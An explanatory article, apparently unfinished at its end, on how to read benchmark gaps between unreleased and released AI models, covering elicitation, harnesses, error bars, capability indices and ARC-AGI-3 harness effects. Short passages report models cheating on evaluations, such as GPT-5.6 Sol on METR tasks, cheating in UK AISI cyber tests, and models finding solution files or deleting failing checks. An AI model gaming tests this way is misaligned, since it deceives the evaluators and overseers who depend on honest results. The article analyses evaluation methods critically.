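# When an Unreleased AI Model Far Outscores Its Released Predecessor on a Standard Test

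## What is being compared when an unreleased model outscores a released one?

AI developers test their language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a rule for marking the answers. They often publish an unreleased model's scores beside those of a model already in service. A much higher score may mean that the unreleased model can do a good deal more, but it can also come from a longer time limit, training aimed at that kind of question, a marking error or luck. Readers can't tell from the published score alone which of these explains the gap.

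Google published scores for Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026. It planned to give access only to selected cybersecurity companies at first, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. Anyone with the Gemini app could already use Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had launched two weeks earlier. At that point, Carbon was a *held-out system*, a model or model version with published scores but no general availability. Argon was the *reference system*, the earlier, deployed version used for comparison. Sometimes the held-out system is only a version of a model, as with o3-preview, which OpenAI tested in 2024 before releasing a different version of o3. A held-out system is different from a *private test set*, which consists of test items that evaluators keep from developers and from the public web.

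A model that has been tested may remain unreleased for several reasons. Some models are unfinished, and engineers test them partway through training to see whether it is working. Others cost too much to run. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in draft announcements leaked in March 2026, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it more efficient before any general release. A third reason, prominent lately, is safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they have released and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. These accounts are better evidence that such models exist than of how far they outperform released ones.

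The reason a model is unreleased can affect its score. An unfinished model may lack the safeguards that make a released one refuse certain questions. NAAIMES, an international network of public AI evaluation bodies, therefore tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to record whether safeguards were on or off. A model too expensive to sell may also get more computation per question in a test than any customer would pay for.

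Whatever the held-out system received beyond the reference is its *extended development*. This can include:

- more pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it;
- fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests;
- new tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

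Outsiders seldom learn the amounts. When Meta presented its Muse Wonder models in October 2026, it credited work "across pretraining and reinforcement learning", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. That statement doesn't show which of the two produced the gain.

### What a score depends on

The *battery* is the fixed set of tests given to both systems. The *harness* is the software that presents tasks to a model, manages its memory and tools, and collects its answers. *Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while answering, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

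*Elicitation* is everything that testers do, at or before the test, to bring out a model's best performance, much as a teacher might remind a pupil to show her working and lend her a calculator. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists prompting a model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Tools and fine-tuning can belong either to elicitation or to extended development. A tool counts as part of the system if it comes with the product, and as part of the elicitation if testers add it for the test.

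All of this fits into one expression:

score = S(model, conditions, battery)

The conditions include the harness, the elicitation and the test-time compute. The battery includes its scoring rule. Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, write the same idea out for a single question. A model *m* receives a question *x* under an interaction protocol π, meaning the standing instructions, the required answer format and so on. It produces a response *r*, which can vary from one run to the next. A function *h* marks the response against the reference answer *y* on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected mark is

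c(m, x, y; π) = E[h(r, y)]

and the benchmark score estimates the average of these marks over all the questions. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the ability of the model by itself. Capability, in the words of Song and colleagues, "is not a protocol-free constant". When they reworded the standing instructions without changing the questions' meaning, on three multiple-choice tests, the models' average scores fluctuated with standard deviations between 0.63 and 2.63 points. Wording alone is therefore an unlikely source of a twenty-point margin on tests of that kind.

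Other conditions matter more, including how much computation a model may use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a study in which the institute raised the usual computation caps for AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. According to The Decoder, success rates rose by up to 25 percent, even though the models were unchanged.

The scoring rule can move a result just as far. In June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on many of the tasks. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if METR discards them. All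 three figures describe the same model and behaviour, and METR regarded none of them as a robust measurement. Smaller scoring choices can matter too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that two extractors, the programs that pick the final answer out of a response, can give identical text different scores.

Suppose now that the two systems take the same battery under different conditions. Adding and subtracting one term splits the gap in two:

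gap = [held-out system under its own conditions − held-out system under the reference's conditions] + [held-out system under the reference's conditions − reference system under its own conditions]

The first bracket is the effect of the conditions, and the second is the effect of the model. Both effects appear in the scores of Sol, which OpenAI at first gave only to "trusted partners". On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Sol scored 91.9 in a mode that delegates work to subagents and 88.8 as a single model. The older GPT-5.5 scored 88.0. The mode accounted for 3.1 points of Sol's 3.9-point lead, and the change of model accounted for the other 0.8.

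The split would be different if one started from GPT-5.5 with subagents, because subagents may not help both systems equally. The AISI study found that newer models gained disproportionately from larger computing budgets.

Equal conditions are also hard to define. NAAIMES calls for identical marking in every comparison but lets prompts and settings depend on the purpose, because results from a poorly suited prompt are little evidence of what a model could do with a better one. A fair comparison can mean using identical settings or putting equal effort into finding the best settings for each system. The unreleased model's lead can be much larger under one definition than under the other.

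### The five parts of a gap

Most readers take a wide margin to mean *capability that transfers*, where the unreleased model is better at the skill and also outscores the released one on other sound tests of it.

*Unequal test conditions* can add to that advantage or produce a higher score without it. Business Standard's *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos* lists scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 54.7 percent with tools, and Sakana AI's Fugu scored 50.0 percent from text alone. Fugu is also software that directs several other companies' models, so the table uses "model" for two different kinds of system.

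*Battery-specific fit* is the part of a gain that does not carry over to fresh tests of the same skill. Its best-known cause is *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model can also learn habits that a particular test rewards without having seen any of its items. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of always guessing, which raises accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions but is harmful in clinical decisions.

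*Scoring errors and selective reporting* both produce a number that misdescribes what happened in the test. A scoring program may reward a model that found the solution file in the test environment or deleted the check it was failing. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Selective reporting happens when a developer publishes only its best runs or most flattering measures. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports a related complaint by Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, that Anthropic published its cybersecurity results for Claude Mythos Preview without a false-positive rate. The omission does not prove that the rate was bad, but readers cannot check it.

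Chance affects a model's score in two ways. The model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and the test's questions are a sample from a much larger supply. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models in NIST's data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

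These parts may not all favor the unreleased model. If it runs in an unfamiliar harness, or with a tight limit on its answers, its lead may be larger than the scores show.

### Two kinds of ceiling

The *capability ceiling* is the best performance a given model can reach under a stated amount of elicitation effort. A measured score is normally only a lower bound on it, because a model that fails with one prompt, harness and budget might succeed with others, and nobody can try every reasonable prompt. The gap may be large. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. METR (2024) suggested that evaluators of dangerous capabilities add a safety margin to what they measure, because later work on the same model could unlock more.

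How much test-time compute matters to the comparison depends on the task. METR (2026) notes that a raw score is enough where further spending hardly changes it, but that where more spending raises the score substantially, the measure needs to account for test-time compute.

The lower bound also holds only if the successes are genuine. Cheating, contamination and careless elicitation can all raise a score above what the model can do on new problems of the same kind. For example, if evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score, the prompts may suit only those questions. NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation and suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the items and keeping the rest for the final result.

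Each score is a lower bound on what a model can do, but subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a lower bound on the difference. If the unreleased model scores 80 and the released one 60, the most they can achieve may differ by more or less than 20 points, depending on how much capability each test run missed. A developer that has spent weeks tuning a harness for its new model, and none on the old one, will tend to publish too large a gap.

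The *test ceiling* is a property of the battery. It is the highest score a test can yield, and the test can't distinguish between systems that reach it. The ceiling can be below 100 percent because flaws in a benchmark can cap the achievable score, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes. If 6 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when differences in its scores can no longer separate models of different capability. For example, Mythos Preview scored 100 on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and a stronger model would get the same score. A test ceiling therefore hides real gains, and a new model can lead by a wide margin only if the reference system scored well below the ceiling.

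### Real gain or fit to the test

If the conditions were equal, the scoring was sound and the margin was too large for chance, there are still two ways to interpret the result, and they lead to different predictions about other tests.

If the gain is real, the unreleased model should also lead on new questions, on private test sets and on tests of the same skill in another format, though the margins will vary with difficulty and test ceilings. If the gain comes from fitting the model to the test, the lead should shrink on new questions and may vanish when the format changes. The original score cannot show which explanation is right. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* with an exam on which a studious scholar and an answer key both get 100 percent, so it takes a different exam to tell them apart.

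Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that benchmark results are not a reliable indicator of general ability. He draws on research into IQ tests, where coaching raises a person's score on the practised task but makes the test a poorer predictor of performance on others, and he argues that language models can be coached much more thoroughly than people. One of his examples is SciEval, a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65 percent of the public physics questions correctly but only 26 percent of dynamically generated ones. Unless the new questions were also harder, much of the first score came from fit to the public questions. Fodor's evidence comes largely from models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, however, so it shows how large this effect can be but not how large it is in any later system.

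There is also evidence that benchmark scores reflect general capabilities to some degree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) estimates underlying capabilities from a large collection of benchmark results and uses the estimates to predict performance on benchmarks of a different kind, with more success than earlier models based on scaling laws. That would be impossible if every benchmark measured only how well developers had prepared for it. But the finding is based on many pooled results, so it gives much less assurance about one developer's lead on one set of tests.

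An unreleased model's lead can come partly from greater skill and partly from fitting to the test. For example, if the model leads by 20 points on the standard test and by 12 on a new test of the same skill and difficulty, about 12 points of the lead carried over to the new test and about 8 came from fitting to the standard one.

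## How large does a margin have to be to count as wide?

In April 2026 Anthropic published scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, beside those of Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest released model at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its test results, reports that it solved 93.9 percent of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while Opus 4.6 solved 80.8 percent. This margin of 13.1 points counts as wide only if chance could not easily have produced it. Even then, the size of the margin is a poor guide to how much better the model is, and some improvement was to be expected in the two months between the models.

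### Ruling out chance

The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if testers drew a fresh set of questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for AI tests. If every answer is simply right or wrong, and a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, then

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Opus 4.6, with p = 0.808 and n = 500, this comes to 1.8 percentage points. For Mythos Preview it comes to 1.1. If the two models had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

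SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

which is 2.1 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs here from about 9 to 17 points. The margin is more than six times its standard error, and two equally good models would almost never differ by that much through luck.

The two models in fact answered the same 500 problems, which allows a sharper comparison. Testers can subtract one model's mark from the other's on each problem and work out the standard error of those differences:

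SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' marks. If the test contains many easy problems, both scores go up and the difference between them hardly changes, so pairing removes that source of chance. Suppose each model took the test once, and Opus 4.6 failed 96 problems and Mythos Preview failed 30. If Opus 4.6 also failed all 30 of those, the models disagree on 66 problems, always in Mythos Preview's favor, and the standard error falls to 1.5 points. If their failures were unrelated, it stays at about 2.1. The same questions are usually hard for different models, so Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in uncertainty. Outsiders need the results for each problem to do this calculation, because a table of averages isn't enough.

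Repeated runs also reduce the uncertainty, but only up to a point. Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's scores over five runs, which reduces the random variation between attempts but not the variation due to which questions are in the test. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, five answers per question instead of one would cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by just over half, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds.

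Questions may also come in related groups, which makes the standard error from the simple formula too small. The SWE-bench problems come from open-source software projects, and a model that does well on one problem from a project may do well on others from it. When Miller accounted for grouping on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. Even if the true standard error for SWE-bench Verified were three times 2.1 points, the 13.1-point margin would still be about twice that error.

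Small tests leave much more room for luck. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, on which Mythos Preview scored 82 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 65.4. That 16.6-point lead is larger than the one on SWE-bench Verified, but its standard error is 6.5 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 29. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Mythos Preview led by 3.2 points with a standard error of 2.6, so chance could easily explain the lead.

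Miller also works out how large a difference a test can reliably detect. On his assumptions about question difficulty, a 198-question test with one answer per question has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, the detectable difference falls to 7.5 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions, even when the models' answers don't vary from run to run.

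### Percentage points near the top of a scale

Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so its successor could gain at most 19.2 points. There was more room for improvement on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, where Opus 4.6 scored 53.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 77.8 percent. That gain of 24.4 points is nearly twice the gain on SWE-bench Verified.

The comparison changes if one looks at odds, the ratio of successes to failures. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 solved 4.2 problems for each one it failed, and Mythos Preview solved 15.4. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of this ratio:

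log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

The log-odds of success rise from 1.44 to 2.73 on SWE-bench Verified, a gap of 1.30, and from 0.14 to 1.25 on SWE-bench Pro, a gap of 1.12. Dividing the old failure rate by the new one also allows for the ceiling. The standard errors below treat the two scores as unpaired and the test items as independent.

| Test | Items | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Margin in points (standard error) | Log-odds gap | Old failure rate ÷ new |
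|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 (2.4) | 1.12 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 (2.1) | 1.30 | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 65.4% | 82.0% | 16.6 (6.5) | 0.88 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 (2.6) | 0.49 | 1.6 |

The gains on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are about equal in log-odds. The two gaps differ by 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.25, which is too small a difference to conclude that the gain on SWE-bench Verified was larger. Which measure matters most depends on the use. Someone who wants as many problems solved as possible cares about the extra 24 solved per hundred on SWE-bench Pro, while someone who has to find and repair each failure cares more that failures on SWE-bench Verified fell by two-thirds.

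Log-odds also have a weakness: they depend heavily on the highest achievable score. The 1.30 assumes that a perfect model would score 100 percent. If faulty problems limited a perfect model to 95 percent, Mythos Preview would have achieved 98.8 percent of what was possible and Opus 4.6 85.1 percent, and the gap in log-odds would be 2.7. This is a practical concern because, as *How good is Mythos?* (2026), an independent analysis of the model's published results, notes, OpenAI had found many faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified.

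### Putting many tests on one scale

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses log-odds to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the probability that model m answers item i correctly is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)))

where θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, and aᵢ is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance.

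*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same curve to the average score on a whole benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. If one takes the log-odds of two models' scores on the same benchmark and subtracts, the difficulty drops out:

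log-odds gap = α_b × (C₁ − C₂)

So the gaps of 1.30 and 1.12 could come from the same difference in capability if the curve for SWE-bench Verified is about 16 percent steeper than the one for SWE-bench Pro. A single comparison isn't enough to estimate the slope. *A Rosetta Stone* (Ho et al.) estimates slopes, difficulties and capabilities together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another.

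The research organization Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI adjusts each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero and the highest achievable score is one. For example, it found errors in 43 percent of the problems in the first three tiers of the original version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, so it scaled up the scores to match. It also takes each model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

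The adjustments deal with known ceilings, but a single number still doesn't show differences between skills. In *A Rosetta Stone*, Claude models tended to do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. A Claude model's lead on a coding test may therefore overstate its general lead. The number also depends on which tests are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight without adding new information.

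### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), with Mythos Preview. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and tests connect the internal results with the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with Epoch's. The company published the values only as points on a chart, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes, so outsiders have had to estimate them from the chart. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an article on the forum LessWrong, puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161.

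To find out whether progress had sped up, Anthropic plotted its best models by date and fitted two straight lines, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after. The *slope ratio* is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. With breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, Anthropic got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. According to the LessWrong article, the lowest ratio comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and the highest comes from a break at Opus 4.6, where it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

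The higher ratio depends almost entirely on one new model and a short interval. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5 and announced Mythos Preview 61 days later, on April 7. At the old rate, the index would have risen by about 2.6 points in that time, but the chart shows a rise of about 8. That is roughly three times the usual pace, not four. The article's author found the same mismatch and suggested that the values read from the chart might be inaccurate.

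Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the capability tests it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that these are also a selection. When it dropped whole families of benchmarks from the calculation, the upward bend remained, although its size varied a good deal.

A second problem is that most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the error bars. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong article, explains that a test whose questions are all of similar difficulty is sensitive only to models near that level. By the standard error formula, a score of 94 percent on 500 questions leaves a model's log-odds about twice as uncertain as a score of 50 percent does. Adding more easy tests does little to fix this, so evaluators need harder tests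 or other evidence, such as transcripts of the model's work.

The slope test can also show an acceleration where there is none. Ho and his colleagues ran a similar test on simulated data with steady progress, counting a doubling of the slope as an acceleration. It gave a false positive 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof. Anthropic chose its breakpoints differently, so the 38 percent does not apply directly to its result, but a ratio of 1.86 is weak evidence of a lasting change in pace.

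Evidence from later models is mixed on whether the change lasted. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 about nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. The company placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend line and Opus 4.7 only 1.0 point above it, according to a passage quoted in a comment on the LessWrong article. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 162.1 and was the first Opus model on the higher line that runs through Mythos Preview, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*. Because an ordinary product release reached the higher line within a few months, Mythos Preview's score is unlikely to have been a fluke.

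### Ahead of which trend?

On USAMO 2026, a set of problems from an American mathematics olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 97.6 percent. That was 55.3 points above Opus 4.6 but only 2.4 above OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A developer whose last model was weak at something can beat that model by a wide margin and still only roughly match its rivals.

The same thing happens with the capability indices, where analysts often express a lead as "months ahead of trend":

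months ahead = 12 × (model's score − trend value on that date)/(trend's rise per year)

By this measure, *How good is Mythos?* puts the model 5 to 7 months ahead of the trend for Anthropic's own models. Anthropic later reported a margin of 5.8 points, which equals about 5 months of progress on a line that rises 13.6 points a year.

The lead is much smaller when measured against all laboratories. Epoch had not published an official score for the model, as Benjamin Todd noted, so *How good is Mythos?* estimated one from the public results and Epoch's code. The estimate was 160.35, about 1 month ahead of trend, with a range from 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests raised the score to 161.5 and the lead to 2 months, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months.

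Those two estimates differ by just over a point. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score from any laboratory has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress. Changing the list of tests therefore doubled the estimated lead. SWE-bench Pro alone accounted for 0.9 points of the second score, and some of that may come from memorized solutions.

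Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the comparison within the Claude family is the right one. That comparison does help measure how much Anthropic's latest round of development achieved, because the company ran largely the same tests on its own models. It can't show whether the whole field sped up, or how far the unreleased model was ahead of what customers could get elsewhere. The estimate of 1 to 2 months is more useful for those questions, even though its range includes almost no lead.

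The answer also varies by skill. When the same analyst pooled several cybersecurity tests, Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and puts the model around 7 months ahead. Most of Epoch's benchmarks measure how well a model can build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. The analyst used a smaller, more mixed set of tests, with few earlier results to define the trend. Epoch's figure is better evidence about exploit building, but it doesn't establish a lead of that size in every kind of cyber work.

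Measuring a gain in months can also exaggerate it when progress on a test has stalled. The same analysis puts Mythos Preview ten months ahead on SWE-bench Verified but only three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had barely moved for almost a year, so the trend line was nearly flat, and even a modest rise would have counted as many months.

### Dating an unreleased model

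Any estimate of how many months ahead a model is also depends on the date assigned to that model. *How good is Mythos?* dates the other models by their general release, but uses the announcement date for Mythos Preview because it had no general release. This favors the unreleased model. If developers usually announced their models two months before releasing them, an unreleased model that was exactly on trend would appear two months ahead.

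By contrast, Epoch dates OpenAI's o3 to its release on April 16, 2025, although OpenAI had shown o3-preview's results months earlier.

The slope ratio is even more sensitive to dates, because the interval is so short. A rise of 8 points in 61 days is a rate of 48 points a year, about three times the old rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32 points a year, about twice the old rate.

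The public got access to a model of about the same level on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz gives its AECI score as 161, about what outsiders had read off the chart for Mythos Preview. If one dates that level of capability to June 9 rather than April 7, Anthropic's lead over its own trend shrinks from about 5 months to 3, and the lead of 1 to 2 months over the whole field disappears. The calculation is rough because Anthropic may have recalculated its index in the meantime. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the model also hands many cybersecurity requests to an older model, so the public still lacked the same capability in that field.

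Counting from when a model first works would be fairer in principle, and it would move Mythos Preview in the other direction. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, only 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. But the other models on the chart were also working inside their companies before release, and developers seldom publish those dates. Without them, a lead of a month or two over other laboratories could simply reflect differences in how long each company waited to release its model.

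## How much of the gap can the test conditions produce?

The best evidence on test conditions comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, released in March 2026. That September, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the same games in two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in one and 99.9 percent in the other. Changing the harness thus moved one model's best score by 37 points, more than Mythos Preview's 24-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro.

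### The games and the score

In each game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and, on each turn, presses a key or selects a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply that knowledge to a series of harder levels. In the game ar25, for example, the player has to notice that movements are mirrored and, on the second level, that the mirror's axis can move.

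The score compares the model's number of actions with a person's. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, gives this rule for each level the model completes:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 percent and a model that takes 100 scores 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. The final score is the average over all the games, with a maximum of 100 percent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move without losing points.

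These rules make the score very sensitive to memory, because a modest change in how well a model plays can produce a large change in its score. A model that finishes a level in half as many actions gets four times the score, up to the cap. A model that forgets what it learned on the first level may get stuck on the second and lose the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, the public set. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through their developers' servers, and reserves a further 55 for a competition. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 13.3 percent on the public set and 7.8 percent on the semi-private set in the same harness. The paper calls the public games "materially easier", but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as the harder set, so a score on one set can't be reliably converted into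 a score on the other.

### Remembering from one move to the next

A reasoning model usually writes out private reasoning before its visible reply. ARC Prize's original harness, which it now calls the Standard harness, discarded this reasoning after each action. Only the visible reply carried over, so the model had to include in it anything it would need later. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

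The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features built by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, OpenAI's term for condensing long histories instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI had already tried both features on Sol in July. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The model produced a sixth as many output tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the same games.

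Bigio and Sanders explain that Sol had been working out each game from scratch on every turn. When it kept its reasoning between turns, it thought less before each move and followed more coherent strategies. Compaction helped it retain what it had learned during long runs. Together, the two features produced the 25-point gain.

Since Sol wrote far less, extra thinking can't explain its improvement. Other experiments are harder to interpret. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction to encourage an AI agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then reminded the agent of its goal and let it continue. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, but the agent also used more tokens. The gain may have come from better organization, more computation or both.

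The Sol experiment has two weaknesses, because a developer ran it on its own model and used public games. ARC Prize, an outside tester, ran Astra on semi-private games. The table gives the scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
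|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the Provider Adapter adds 36 to 80 points over the Standard harness. With effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

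ARC Prize runs each test only once, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Even if Astra had scored either 0 or 100 on each of the 55 games, the standard error of the 35.9-point difference would be less than 7 points.

Besides memory, the format of the input can greatly affect a model's score in these games. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several formats. When the model received the grid as a table of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. When it received a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, against a human baseline of about 10. When it could also write and run code, it needed 6. Under the scoring rule, those results range from zero to the cap. Banwait tried each format only once, on one level, so the exact numbers mean little.

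Effects this large are specific to long, interactive tasks. In the study by Song and colleagues, rewording the instructions on multiple-choice tests had a far smaller effect. A model answers a multiple-choice question in one turn, with no earlier turns to remember, while an ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of moves.

### Astra's 99.9 and Sol's 7.8

OpenAI claimed on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News outlets, including the technology site TNW, put this figure next to Sol's 7.8 percent. However, Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admitted the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

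The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent. Both are semi-private scores from the Standard harness. The apparent gap then splits into two parts:

99.9 − 7.8 = (99.9 − 62.7) + (62.7 − 7.8) = 37.2 + 54.9

About 40 percent of the 92-point gap came from the test conditions, mostly the harness. The remaining 55 points are still a large lead, and Astra's score is eight times Sol's.

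Sol reached 38.3 percent when it kept its reasoning, a score OpenAI measured on the public set of games. Comparing that score with Astra's 99.9 percent brings the harnesses closer together but mixes the sets of games.

TNW's correction contains a mix-up of this kind. It says that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. The 30.2 percent matches the semi-private set score in ARC Prize's *Results*, but Banwait lists Nvidia's result as a self-reported score on public games. The harness may have improved performance, but part of the gain could come from the change of games.

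Such mistakes are easy to make. In November 2026, the ARC Prize results page still listed Astra's 99.95 percent and Sol's 7.78 percent in the same column.

### Which harness is fairer?

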